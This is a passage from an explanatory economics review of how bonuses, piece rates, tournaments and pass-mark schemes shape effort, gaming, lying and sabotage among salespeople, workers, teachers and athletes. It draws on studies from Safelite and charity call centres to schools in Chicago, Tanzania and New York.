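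Instead, total sales at those dealerships fell by about 5 per cent, which cost more than 45 million dollars in revenue over four months. Fewer dealers finished the month just short of the target with the larger bonus. Some sold enough extra cars to pass it, while others sold fewer of the models that counted towards it. Some of the dealers who sold fewer seem to have turned to the models with the smaller bonus, but overall sales of those models still fell. Pierce and colleagues think dealers neglected one target to avoid a loss on another. Both groups of dealers had cutoffs, so the experiment doesn't show how a commission would have compared, but it suggests that making a cutoff feel more important can reduce sales.

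Managers who have their own quotas can game them through the people they manage. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used sales-pay records from 244 firms. Sales managers who were close to their own quota had a personal reason to keep poor performers and to lower those performers' quotas. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13 to 15 per cent of the cases in which a poor performer kept the job or got a new quota.

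### Quality under piece rates

Most studies of piece rates compare them with hourly wages, not with bonuses for reaching a cutoff. They therefore show how much unmeasured quality falls when a firm starts to pay for quantity, but not whether such a bonus would have done less harm.

The best-known study of piece rates is Edward Lazear's, published in 2000. The American company Safelite moved its windscreen fitters from hourly wages to piece rates, and output per worker rose by about 44 per cent. Roughly half of this increase came from the same people fitting more windscreens. Quality didn't noticeably suffer, but Safelite was in effect measuring it too, because a badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon afterwards and the company could tell who had fitted it. That person had to replace it in their own time.

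In 2000, Harry Paarsch and Bruce Shearer estimated from the payroll records of a tree-planting firm in British Columbia that piece rates raised the number of trees planted by about 23 per cent. Part of this gain had no value, because the planters also worked less carefully. Shearer later ran an experiment in which planters worked under both fixed wages and piece rates, and planted about 20 per cent more on piece rates. *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) reports that quality in that experiment was similar under the two systems.

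When Fuhai Hong and colleagues offered 126 workers in Chinese factories a bonus for each extra piece, the workers produced more pieces but also more defects. The effect was much stronger among workers whose basic pay was a flat wage than among those already on a piece rate. Workers who had always been paid by the piece may already have been sacrificing most of the quality they were willing to give up for speed.

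An experiment with charity fundraisers shows in more detail how a commission can increase a measured result without increasing its value. In *Incentives, Distortions, and Peers*, Gallen, Gallen and colleagues (2016) hired students to telephone past donors and ask for pledges, which donors would later pay by post. Some callers earned 10 dollars an hour. Most of the others earned 60 per cent of the pledges they collected, with a guaranteed minimum wage. The callers thought the experiment was about the wording of the request. A supervisor sat in the room but deliberately did not watch them.

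Callers on commission made about 34 more calls a day than those on hourly pay and collected almost 50 per cent more in pledges per call. But it isn't clear that the charity received any more money. With outliers excluded, donors gave 17 per cent less when the caller was on commission. One very large gift affects the comparison, so the evidence that commissions reduced donations is weaker than the evidence that donations didn't rise in line with pledges.

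The researchers recorded the callers' side of the conversations and found that callers broke the rules in two ways. Callers on hourly pay asked someone other than the listed donor for money in about 0.5 per cent of calls, and pressed reluctant people to accept a pledge card in about 1.5 per cent. Commission raised these figures by about one and two percentage points respectively. A caller who offers to send a card "for 20 dollars" so that the donor can decide later adds 20 dollars to the measure, though the charity may receive nothing.

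Rule-breaking also seems to have spread among callers. Gallen and colleagues estimate that if all of a caller's colleagues moved from hourly pay to commission, the caller would ask the wrong person for money about 60 per cent more often. Extra effort didn't spread in the same way. But only 30 people took part, and those offered a commission were less likely to accept the job, so some of the differences may reflect who chose to work under each plan.

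Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest one reason studies of quality disagree. A researcher can detect careless work only by measuring quality, but if quality is easy to measure, the employer can usually measure it too and penalise bad work. The studies with the best data may therefore come from workplaces where workers neglect quality least.

They also found that piece rates can improve quality. They hired temporary workers for two days to prepare fundraising letters, and paid some $9 an hour and others $8 plus 20 cents per envelope. Those on the piece rate produced about as much as the others and made fewer mistakes.

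Al-Ubaydli and colleagues think the workers inferred from how they were paid that an employer who bothered to count envelopes probably checked them too. A laboratory experiment that varied only the manager's ability to monitor supported this explanation. If it is right, the benefit depends on workers not knowing how closely they are watched, and someone who did the same job for a year might discover that nobody checked the envelopes.

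### Holding back to protect the rate

Piece rates can also reduce output. If workers expect the employer to respond to good results by cutting the rate or raising the quota, they have a reason to hide how much they could do. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a factory pays 1 dollar a piece, and a worker can make either 80 or 100 pieces a day. The extra 20 pieces earn 20 dollars and take effort the worker values at 8 dollars, for a net gain of 12 dollars a day. But if managers see the worker make 100 pieces, they will decide that the job is easy and cut the rate to 80 cents. The worker then has to make 100 pieces to earn the 80 dollars that 80 pieces used to earn, and the extra effort leaves the worker 8 dollars a day worse off than before. If managers take a month to react, a worker who expects to stay more than about six weeks after the cut does better to make 80 pieces a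 day from the start.

The sociologist Donald Roy described this behaviour in 1952, after working as a drill operator in an American machine shop. On easy jobs the operators produced much less than they could, because they believed that higher earnings would lead managers to cut the rate. They also slowed down on hard jobs, where even fast work wouldn't earn them more than the basic hourly wage the company guaranteed. The guarantee created a cutoff in the piece rate, and operators who couldn't reach it behaved much like the sellers with no hope of a bonus.

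Later studies suggest that the problem depends on how the employer sets sales quotas. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair reported in 2011 that a contact lens maker raised salespeople's quotas after they had sold more, which gave them a reason to hold back. When Kishore and colleagues ran the same test at the drug company, they found no link between a group's sales in one quarter and its quota in the next. The company was aware of the danger and left the most recent quarter's sales out of its formula. It based quotas on the growth of the industry and its own total sales, along with facts about the territory such as its number of pharmacies.

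In theory, an employer could also overcome the ratchet effect by paying more at the start, to make up for the tougher terms that good results will bring later. Kishore and colleagues say that firms rarely do this. A credible promise to keep the rate fixed would work too, but managers who discover that a job is much easier than they thought will be tempted to break the promise.

Detailed records make the ratchet effect worse, because they show an employer how much more a worker could produce. An employer who knew only that a seller had passed a quota couldn't tell whether the seller had barely managed it or could have sold twice as much. But a firm that pays a pass/fail bonus may still know the exact sales, as the drug company did under its old plan. The ratchet effect depends on how much detail managers see when they set the next target, not on how much detail the pay formula uses.

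### Which gaming to expect from each scheme

A bonus at a cutoff tempts people just below it to lie about their results or bring orders forward. Those who have already passed the cutoff, or have no hope of reaching it, have reason to coast or save orders for later. How much the timing of sales changes depends on how easily customers will move an order. Proportional pay removes most of the reason to shift sales, but it rewards every falsely reported unit and every corner cut, at all levels of performance. A commission rate that rises with sales leads sellers to bunch deals together and give discounts. The ratchet effect can arise under any of these plans if good results make the next target harder.

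Most of the evidence that cutoffs cause more lying comes from one laboratory experiment, and the evidence that commissions cause more neglect than bonuses comes from one drug company. None of the workplace studies compared outright falsification under the two kinds of pay. An employer who can check quality, as Safelite could, has good reason to prefer a constant rate. Where important work isn't measured, a bonus that people can reach early may protect some of that work, though the employer would lose sales.

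## Evidence from rankings and tournaments on sabotage

Pay that depends on rank gives people a reason to sabotage their colleagues. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of economic research, gives the example of Microsoft, which ranked its employees against one another. The company rewarded people at the top, and people at the bottom often feared for their jobs. One engineer reported that colleagues openly sabotaged each other's work. Others did it more quietly, by withholding information.

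A single prize for the best performer is a coarse reward, so evidence from tournaments shows whether coarse rewards prevent sabotage. It also shows why the answer depends on something other than the number of reward levels.

### How a tournament motivates work

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed a contest between two workers. The worker with the higher output earns $W_1$ and the other earns $W_2$, however close the result.

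Suppose one seller expects to sell $m$ units and the rival expects to sell $n$, and luck affects both totals. The seller wins if $m-n$ is greater than the rival's luck minus the seller's own. If $G$ is the cumulative distribution of that difference in luck, the chance of winning is $G(m-n)$, and expected pay is $W_2+(W_1-W_2)\,G(m-n)$. The gain from raising $m$ by a little is the derivative, $(W_1-W_2)\,g(m-n)$, where $g$ is the density of the difference in luck. The seller keeps adding effort until this gain equals the marginal cost of effort, $C'(m)$. Two sellers with the same costs make the same choice, so $m=n$ and

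$$(W_1-W_2)\,g(0)=C'(m)$$

The left side is the prize gap times the chance that one more sale decides the winner.

This is the earlier expression for a bonus at a cutoff, with the rival's total in place of the cutoff. But luck also moves the rival's total, which makes the contest noisier. If each seller's luck has a standard deviation of 8 units, a 200-dollar prize gap makes one more sale worth 7.05 dollars to each of two equal rivals, compared with 9.97 dollars for a seller at the cutoff of a 200-dollar bonus. The gap would have to be 284 dollars to match a commission of 10 dollars a unit.

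Lazear and Rosen showed that, if workers don't mind risk, the right gap between the winner's and loser's prizes produces the same effort as the best piece rate. A bonus for beating a fixed standard can do the same. They suggested that firms choose between these schemes partly by what is cheapest to measure. A salesperson's output is easy to count, so salespeople typically earn piece rates. Judging which of two executives is better is much easier than measuring what an executive adds to profits, so executives compete for promotion.

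### How the same prize rewards sabotage

A seller can also win by lowering the rival's total. Reducing the rival's total by one sale changes the difference between them as much as adding one to the seller's own, so each is worth $(W_1-W_2)\,g(0)$ to the seller. Sellers therefore sabotage each other until the effort, risk and guilt of doing more damage would outweigh that gain. A smaller prize gap reduces both sabotage and honest work. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that firms that reward people relative to one another should narrow their pay differences somewhat.

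Suppose two sellers each sell 84 units on average without extra effort. Selling $x$ more units costs a seller effort worth $5x^2/16$ dollars, and destroying $s$ of the rival's sales costs $5s^2/4$ dollars. Each sale is worth 10 dollars to the employer. The table shows what each seller does at different prize gaps. The last column is the value of the additional sales that survive sabotage, minus the cost of the seller's effort and sabotage.

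| Prize gap | Extra sales from effort | Sales lost to sabotage | Average total | Net gain per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 0 | 0 | 84 | 0 dollars |
| 142 | 8 | 2 | 90 | 35 |
| 170 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 91.2 | 36 |
| 284 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 20 |

Sabotage lowers the best gap from 284 dollars to 170 and the net gain per seller from 80 dollars to 36. Total sales are still highest at the widest gap, so an employer who looked only at sales would set the gap too wide.

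This sabotage comes from paying sellers according to how they compare with each other, not from the coarseness of the prize. The employer could pay each seller 10 dollars for every unit by which they outsell the other, and deduct 10 dollars for every unit by which they fall behind. That scheme is as fine-grained as a commission, but each sale the rival loses still leaves the seller 10 dollars better off. The employer could also pay a 200-dollar bonus to anyone who reaches 100 units. That bonus has only two levels, but it gives sellers no reason to harm each other. All four schemes below lead each seller to make about 16 extra sales.

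| | Two levels of pay | Pay changes with every unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay depends on the seller's own total | Bonus of 200 dollars at 100 units: no sabotage | Commission of 10 dollars: no sabotage |
| Pay depends on a comparison with the rival | Prize gap of 284 dollars: 4 sales destroyed | 10 dollars for each unit ahead: 4 sales destroyed |

Whether pay is relative, which varies by row, determines whether anyone has a reason to sabotage. Changing the granularity, which varies by column, does not change the sabotage. An employer therefore has to judge granularity and relative pay separately.

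The same applies to forced ranking, in which managers must put fixed shares of their staff into each grade. *Lying in Competitive Environments* (Dato, Feess and Nieken, 2022), drawing on work by Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, describes a common version in which the top 20 per cent receive large rewards and the bottom 10 per cent may lose their jobs. A firm could keep the three grades but define each by a fixed standard. The grades would be just as coarse, but one employee's success would no longer take a top grade away from another.

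### Experiments on the size of the prize

People who sabotage colleagues usually hide it, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, ran an experiment with 336 students in Germany. The students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, with one employer and three workers. The employer set the total pay and the gap between the winner's prize and the two losers' prizes, which could be zero. Each worker then chose how much effort to make, which raised their own output, and how much to sabotage, which lowered the output of both rivals. Both cost money. A random number also raised or lowered each worker's output.

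The table compares each prize gap with equal pay. The predictions assume that workers care only about money.

| Prize gap | Effort: predicted rise | Effort: actual rise | Sabotage: predicted rise | Sabotage: actual rise | Output: predicted rise | Output: actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 | −1.5 |
| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 | 12 | +2.8 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 | 18 | +4.9 |
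| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 | 24 | +4.7 |

A wider pay gap increased both effort and sabotage, but by less than the theory predicts. At the widest gap, each worker put in about 21 more units of effort than under equal pay, but the two rivals together destroyed about 16 more units of that worker's output, so the employer gained fewer than five units per worker.

Some workers sabotaged each other even under equal pay, when they had nothing to win. In the main version of the experiment, average sabotage was 5.7 units under equal pay and 11.0 under tournaments. The instructions for that version used neutral language, calling the two activities A and B. When Harbring and Irlenbusch described the setting as a workplace and used the word "sabotage", the overall average fell from 9.5 units to 7.1. Some of the sabotage in such experiments may therefore occur because it seems harmless in a laboratory.

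Letting the four participants exchange messages had a larger effect. Sabotage fell to 4.4 units and average output more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7. Employers in these groups chose equal pay about 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as in the main version, and workers responded with high effort. But these effects on effort and sabotage disappeared in the final round, when participants had no future cooperation to protect.

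Employers also seem to anticipate sabotage. In an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, employers chose a tournament in about 85 per cent of rounds when workers could not sabotage, compared with 59 per cent when they could. In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Huffman, employers set smaller prize gaps when workers could choose to destroy either all of a rival's output or none of it.

These experiments show that a stronger relative incentive produces more sabotage. All of the tournaments had two levels of pay, so they don't test whether a finer ranking would produce more or less.

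### Marking down rivals

When an employer asks workers to judge one another, a worker can lower a colleague's score without damaging the colleague's work, which gives the colleague less reason to work hard. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) tested this by having people compete at a real task and then assess their rivals' performance. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, participants understated their rivals' achievements, and this weakened everyone's incentive to work.

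*Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty* (Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014) describes an experiment by Rigdon and D'Esterre in which some participants graded themselves and others graded their opponent. Participants were more willing to inflate their own scores than to lower a rival's. An employer who replaces self-reports with reports from competitors may therefore get less dishonesty, though the errors will push scores down instead of up.

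### Ranks with no prize attached

People may sabotage each other even when there is no prize for ranking higher. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) paid participants a flat amount for a task, so their results had no effect on their earnings. Participants who learned their rank worked significantly harder than those who didn't. In another group, participants learned their rank and could also pay to lower other people's results. Some did, and that group worked significantly less hard than the group that saw the ranking but couldn't sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler think people worked less because they expected others to sabotage their results.

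Dato and colleagues point out that Charness and colleagues didn't give people without rank information the chance to cheat, so nobody knows how many of them would have cheated anyway, perhaps out of annoyance with the task. This concern is reasonable, since Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment found sabotage even under equal pay. Even so, a firm that stops paying for rank but still publishes a league table can't assume that sabotage will stop.

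### Lying about one's own results

Tournaments could also encourage people to misreport their own work. In the anagram experiment, the tournament led to about as many false claims as the piece rate, and far fewer than the target. Faravelli and colleagues found a clearer difference when they asked 119 students at an Australian university to solve number puzzles and report their scores, with no check before payment. On a piece rate of 1 dollar per puzzle, 45 per cent overstated their score, compared with 63 per cent in a tournament between two students. Those who lied exaggerated by about the same amount under both schemes.

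That tournament was relative but not coarse, because the winner's pay still rose with every puzzle reported. The student who reported more puzzles earned 2 dollars for each one, and the other earned nothing. This made some lies much more profitable than they were under the piece rate. If a student had solved nine puzzles and a rival reported ten, claiming 11 would gain the student 22 dollars in the tournament, compared with 2 dollars under the piece rate.

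Dato and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of competition on lying from the effect of money. Each participant privately saw a random result, high or low, and then reported it. In the contest, a high report beat a low one and won the larger payment, and chance settled ties. In the individual version, a random draw imitated an opponent's behaviour, so that lying raised a participant's expected pay by the same amount as in the contest. In the contest, 57.4 per cent of reports were high, compared with 53.9 per cent in the individual version, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

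In a third version, nobody competed, but a bystander lost money whenever the participant won. High reports fell to 49.6 per cent, significantly lower than in the contest. Dato and colleagues conclude that a desire to win makes people lie more, while reluctance to harm someone may make them lie less, and that these effects largely cancel out in a contest. If so, much of the additional lying in other tournaments could come from larger financial stakes. A firm that replaced a tournament with an equally strong individual bonus would remove the reason for sabotage but might not reduce lying much.

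### A call centre with a prize for the better of two workers

In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) observed both kinds of misconduct in a real job. They hired 81 people in Chicago to phone for charity donations during a single 2.5-hour shift. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

Each list of contacts mixed recent donors with strangers from telephone directories. Only 0.6 per cent of calls to strangers produced a pledge, compared with 7.1 per cent of calls to recent donors. The charity wanted new donors, so callers had to work through the list in order. A caller who wanted more pledges could skip the strangers and pretend to have phoned them.

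If a caller skipped a stranger and marked the number as wrong or disconnected, it was removed from the list and the charity lost a possible donor. If the caller marked it as unanswered, it stayed on the list for the next caller, who was a competitor in the groups with a prize. Flory and colleagues counted marking skipped numbers as unanswered as sabotage because it wasted the rival's time. They later compared the lists with the telephone records.

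One group earned a flat 12 dollars an hour. Another earned 8 dollars an hour, with a prize of 8 more for whichever of two workers raised more in pledges. A third group had the same prize but an unexpectedly high base wage of 16 dollars an hour.

| | Flat pay | Prize, low base wage | Prize, high base wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Skipped a stranger and lied about it | 50% | 94% | 69% |
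| Passed a skipped number to the next caller (sabotage) | 31% | 63% | 47% |
| Removed a skipped number from the list (other cheating) | 31% | 69% | 50% |

The prize roughly doubled both kinds of lie. But in a group of 16, sabotage rose from five workers to ten, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Sabotage was also no more common than the other kind of cheating, even though it helped a competitor in two ways, by saving their own time and wasting the rival's. The five workers on flat pay who ticked "no answer" had no prize to win, so some callers may have chosen it because it was the most believable lie.

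Callers almost never used a more harmful method, which was to tell the charity not to call past donors they hadn't reached. This would have destroyed the rival's best prospects, but callers did it with only 0.6 per cent of the past donors they hadn't phoned. They had little reason to expect that anyone would find out, so Flory and colleagues suggest that conscience or social norms held them back.

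The higher base wage didn't change the value of winning, so a worker interested only in money had just as much reason to cheat. Misconduct still fell, and callers raised more money. Flory and colleagues think workers were repaying the employer's generosity. The overall fall in misconduct is close to statistically significant, but the separate falls in sabotage and in other cheating are not. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's laboratory experiment, doubling total pay increased effort but left sabotage unchanged. The results may differ partly because the callers received more than the job advertisement had promised.

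The experiment had no group with an individual bonus for reaching a fixed target, so it can't show how much of the misconduct came from competing with a colleague and how much from having any bonus at all. Flory and colleagues let another 17 workers choose between flat pay and the prize with the low base wage, and 16 of them chose flat pay. A firm that used such a prize might have to pay more to attract staff.

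### Football's three-point rule

Sport provides most of the other field evidence, because referees record fouls. Football leagues used to award two points for a win and one for a draw, and later raised a win to three. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied the change in Spain by comparing league matches with the same teams' matches in a competition whose rewards had stayed the same, which helps to rule out general changes in how the teams played.

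Chowdhury and Gürtler report that after the change, teams fielded more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, and committed more fouls. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta treat the additional attackers as a sign of more productive effort, and the additional defenders and fouls as signs of more sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch object that these are only rough indicators of effort and sabotage in tournament theory. Defending is a legitimate part of football, so the additional fouls are better evidence of sabotage than the additional defenders.

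When football leagues raised the reward for a win from two points to three and kept a draw at one, the gap between a win and a draw widened from one point to two. The signal was as coarse as before, since a match still had three possible results, but a leading team now had more to lose from a late equaliser. Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons (2010) compared Spanish seasons before and after the change and found that winning teams became more likely to have a player sent off.

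Evidence from ordinary workplaces is scarcer. A survey of Australian employees, published by Drago and Garvey in 1998, found that people helped each other less when promotion incentives were strong. Refusing to help is a mild form of sabotage, and for many employers it may be a more common problem than active sabotage. But employees may not answer questions about it candidly, and firms with strong promotion incentives may differ in other ways.

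### Whether hiding the standings helps

A contestant who can see the scores knows when sabotage is worthwhile and whom to target. In the earlier example, suppose each seller's luck is spread evenly over the year, the prize gap is 284 dollars and sabotage takes place only in the second half. Destroying one of the rival's sales is worth about 14 dollars to either seller if they are tied in July, and about 2 dollars if they are 16 units apart.

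Results from sport suggest that sabotage is more common in close contests. Corral and colleagues found that players were generally less likely to be sent off when one team was well ahead. Brown and Chowdhury found that jockeys in British horse racing were more likely to obstruct other horses in races where the better horses carry extra weight to make the contest more even.

Hiding the scores in July doesn't reduce average sabotage in the two-seller example. When scores are hidden, each seller acts on the average value of destroying a sale, 10 dollars, and destroys four sales. With open scores, sellers in close contests destroy more than four and the rest destroy fewer, and the average is again four. The exact match depends on the assumed costs, but the example shows that secrecy can change where sabotage happens without reducing it.

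Keeping interim results secret can help more when there are several competitors, because it stops them from all targeting the leader. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) ran contests among three people over several rounds. Contestants sabotaged whoever led at the start of the final round more than they sabotaged the others. People who expected this worked less in the early rounds, because a lead would make them a target. When the researchers kept the early results secret, contestants worked harder in those rounds.

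According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, secrecy restored early effort, but that doesn't show that it reduced total sabotage. Secrecy is also hard to maintain in workplaces where colleagues can see who gets promoted or who won last year's prize.

### Whether fewer ranks help

Reducing the number of ranks, like replacing a commission with a bonus, gives fewer people a reason to misbehave but may give each of them a stronger one. Suppose each of ten sellers can change places only with a neighbour in the ranking. If every place is worth 50 dollars more than the one below it, all ten have 50 dollars at stake. If the employer replaces the ten ranks with a top five and a bottom five, and keeps the 450-dollar difference between first and last place, only the sellers in fifth and sixth place have anything at stake, but for each of them it is now 450 dollars.

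If sabotaging a neighbour costs a seller 30 dollars, all ten sellers have a reason to do it under ten ranks, but only the two at the boundary do under two ranks. If it costs 100 dollars, nobody has a reason under ten ranks, but those two still do under two ranks. The employer could remove their reason in the 100-dollar case by cutting the difference between the groups to 50 dollars, but this would weaken the incentive, and honest effort would probably fall too.

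Where the boundary between winning and losing falls also affects who gets sabotaged. When only the top performer wins, contestants gain most by sabotaging the ablest rival, and talented people may decide not to compete. When everyone except the worst performer wins, contestants gain more by keeping a weak rival in last place. Able people then have less to fear, but the harm shifts to people who may already be struggling.

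In theory, sabotaging a single rival is also less worthwhile when there are more competitors. One more sale improves a seller's position against every rival, whereas sabotaging one colleague improves it against that colleague alone. Among equally able sellers, destroying one rival's sale is worth as much as making one more sale in a contest between two, but only a fifth as much in a contest among six. This effect disappears if a single act harms every rival, as when someone withholds information from the whole team.

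In an earlier experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch varied both the number of competitors and the share of them who won. The number of competitors had virtually no effect, but each act of sabotage damaged all the rivals, so the theory predicts that adding competitors would not reduce sabotage. A balanced mix of winners and losers seemed to encourage productive work. Every version had two levels of pay, so the experiment tested where to put the boundary between them but not how many levels to have.

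None of the experiments described here compares rankings with few and many levels while keeping the strength of the incentive the same. Chowdhury and Gürtler noted in 2015 that even the theory of sabotage in contests with several different prizes had yet to be worked out, and that there were no field experiments on sabotage outside sport. The call-centre study has since provided such an experiment, but it ranked workers in pairs, so it could not vary the number of ranks.

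## Evidence from schools and hospitals

Governments often judge thousands of schools or hospitals against the same cutoff, and their records show what happens to pupils and patients on either side of it. Some cutoffs have led staff to neglect people or falsify results, while others seem to have improved the service. The outcome depends on where the cutoff is set, who controls the score and whether getting someone past the cutoff has any value beyond meeting the target.

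### Pupils near and far from the pass mark

No Child Left Behind, a US federal law of 2002, judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. A pupil who improves from far below the standard to just below it adds nothing to that share. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied Chicago's public schools, which introduced a similar local system in 1996 and came under the federal one in 2002. After each reform, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. The evidence of gains among the strongest pupils was mixed.

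Neal and Schanzenbach also quote a press report in which a teacher describes how schools chose whom to help. Staff had to cross off the pupils who would never pass, then those who would pass if they took the test the next day, and work with whoever was left.

The standard was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, and Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that its level determines which pupils get teachers' time. A lower pass mark would bring more weak pupils within reach of passing but also leave more pupils safely above it. The study compares pupils before and after the reforms, so other changes in the schools may have contributed to the results. Still, the pattern fits the earlier formula for a noisy cutoff, which predicts that the return to helping a pupil is highest near the pass mark.

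### Paying for every pupil's rank

Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, proposed a scheme without a pass mark. In the version that researchers later tested in Tanzania, it works like this:

1. The organisers sort pupils from many schools into groups with similar scores on last year's test.
2. At the end of the year they test everyone again and rank each pupil within the group.
3. A teacher earns points for each pupil's rank, from zero for a pupil in the bottom 1 per cent of the group to 99 for one in the top 1 per cent.
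4. Every point pays the same amount, whichever group the pupil is in.

Suppose there is $1,000 to pay out for 100 pupils, 40 in a weak group and 60 in a strong one. Each point is then worth about 20 cents. A pupil at the top of either group earns the teacher about $20, and a pupil in the middle of either earns the teacher about $10.

A pupil's percentile is roughly the chance of beating a typical member of the group, so each pupil is effectively in a tournament like the one between two sellers. $P$ is the payment for a top-ranked pupil, and $g$ is the density of the difference in luck between two pupils. If all teachers work equally hard, the rivals are evenly matched, and one more mark is worth $P\,g(0)$ to the teacher, whether the pupil is weak or strong.

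The table compares this scheme with two that use pass marks. It shows how much a teacher gains by raising a pupil's expected score by one mark, assuming that luck in the test has a standard deviation of 8 marks. If pupils' expected scores are spread evenly from 10 to 90, all three schemes cost an average of 10 dollars a pupil.

| Pupil's expected score | 20 dollars for reaching 50 | 5 dollars each for reaching 20, 40, 60 and 80 | Pay for percentile, up to 20 dollars |
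|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.04 dollars | 0.23 dollars | 0.71 dollars |
| 40 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 70 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

The single pass mark gives teachers almost no reason to help pupils 20 marks away from it. Four pass marks spread the incentive much more evenly but make it weak, because most of the money depends on how much pupils already knew. Pay for percentile compares pupils only with others who started at the same level, so the money depends on their progress during the year.

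Barlevy and Neal showed that, under certain conditions, this leads teachers to put in the amount of effort that is best for society. The contests have to be fair, which requires good data on pupils' starting levels. Equal pay for each point doesn't guarantee equal attention. If an hour of teaching raises a strong pupil's score by more than a weak pupil's, the teacher gains more by helping the strong one.

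Barlevy and Neal point out that because only ranks matter, the authorities can write a completely new test each year without making its scores comparable with the last one's, so teachers gain little by drilling old questions. The authorities can follow long-term progress with a separate test that doesn't affect pay. Sabotage would also be hard, because most of a teacher's rivals work in other schools.

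### A trial of both schemes in Tanzania

*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) comp
ares two bonus schemes in 180 Tanzanian primary schools, pay for percentile and a scheme based on pass marks. The researchers randomly assigned 60 schools to each scheme and 60 to a control group with no bonuses. The trial lasted two years and covered the first three grades. Both schemes had a budget of about 3 dollars a pupil, and the average bonus was about half a month's pay.

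The pass-mark scheme, called Levels, paid teachers for each pupil who mastered a skill in the curriculum, such as reading a sentence or subtracting. Each subject had two to five skills per grade. The organisers set aside a fixed sum for each skill and divided it by the number of pupils who passed, so harder skills earned teachers more per pupil. In the first year, a third-grade teacher earned $0.33 for each pupil who could add and $1.74 for each who could multiply.

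The results did not support the researchers' predictions, based on simulations, that pay for percentile would produce more total effort and that teachers under Levels would concentrate on pupils in the middle. The table gives the gains in maths and Kiswahili after two years, compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

| | Levels | Pay for percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Test that decided the bonuses | 0.22 | 0.13 |
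| Separate test with no money attached | 0.10 | 0.04 |

A gain of 0.22 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The difference between the schemes could be due to chance on either test, so the safest conclusion is that Levels did at least as well. On the test that did not affect bonuses, the gain under pay for percentile was too small to distinguish from zero. Mbiti and colleagues think pupils simply tried harder on the test that decided the bonuses, and teachers had a reason to encourage that effort.

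In the first year, teachers under both schemes helped the strongest pupils most, particularly under pay for percentile. *Left Behind by Optimal Design* (2018), an earlier draft of the study, emphasised this result. By the second year, the researchers found no clear difference in gains between weak and strong pupils under either scheme. Scores under Levels also didn't bunch at the pass marks, as they would have if teachers had helped pupils only until they could pass. In a cheaper, later phase of the programme, Schipper, Mbiti and Romero (2022) again found no systematic differences between pupils with high and low starting scores.

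Having several pass marks seems to have reduced the neglect seen in Chicago, because most pupils had one within reach. Under Levels, teachers also knew what their pupils needed to learn next, whereas a rank depends on the results of pupils they did not know. Teachers on pay for percentile expected bonuses 18 per cent lower than those under Levels did, which may have discouraged them. The organisers also lacked ideal data. First-grade pupils had no earlier scores, so the organisers grouped them by their school's past results, and about a fifth of pupils went into a group of unknown ability. But the results were similar when the researchers left out the first grade.

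The trial didn't test a single pass mark, so it doesn't support using one. It also changed two things at once, since pay for percentile was both finer than Levels and relative. Levels is more practical for a poor country, though, because it needs only one test a year and no record of each pupil's progress. It was also clearly the cheaper way to raise scores once Mbiti and colleagues counted the running costs.

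Trials of pay for percentile elsewhere have had mixed results. *Pay by Design* describes a trial in 216 schools in western China, where pay for percentile outperformed schemes based on a class's average score or average gain and helped pupils of all abilities. Those simpler schemes had no pass marks, so the result supports comparing similar pupils rather than using any particular number of performance levels. According to Mbiti and colleagues, pay for percentile had no overall effect in Uganda but raised scores in schools that had textbooks.

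### Who marks the test

In Tanzania, outside teams ran the tests, checked pupils against photographs and scored the answers electronically. In New York, teachers marked their own school's papers for the Regents Examinations, which pupils had to pass to finish high school. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, pupils in English were five times as likely to score 65, the pass mark, as 64, and in history they were 14 times as likely.

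*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found that teachers systematically raised scores that fell just short of important cutoffs. An earlier version of the study estimated that teachers inflated about 40 per cent of scores near the cutoffs.

Teachers may have done this mainly to help their pupils. The Fordham Institute's *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York* reports a suggestion that inflating scores had become a cultural norm in the city's high schools, a practice that spared pupils from retaking exams or missing out on a more advanced diploma. If so, removing teachers' bonuses wouldn't have stopped it, because the cutoff would still have mattered to the pupils.

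Inflating a pupil's score raised the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. Dee and colleagues think the extra marks kept weaker pupils from dropping out but removed the pressure on stronger pupils to learn the basics properly. Teachers were more likely to raise the score of a strong pupil who had just missed a cutoff, but far more weak pupils had just missed one. In the earlier version of their paper, Dee and colleagues estimated that without the inflated marks, the gap in graduation rates between black and white pupils would have been about 5 per cent larger.

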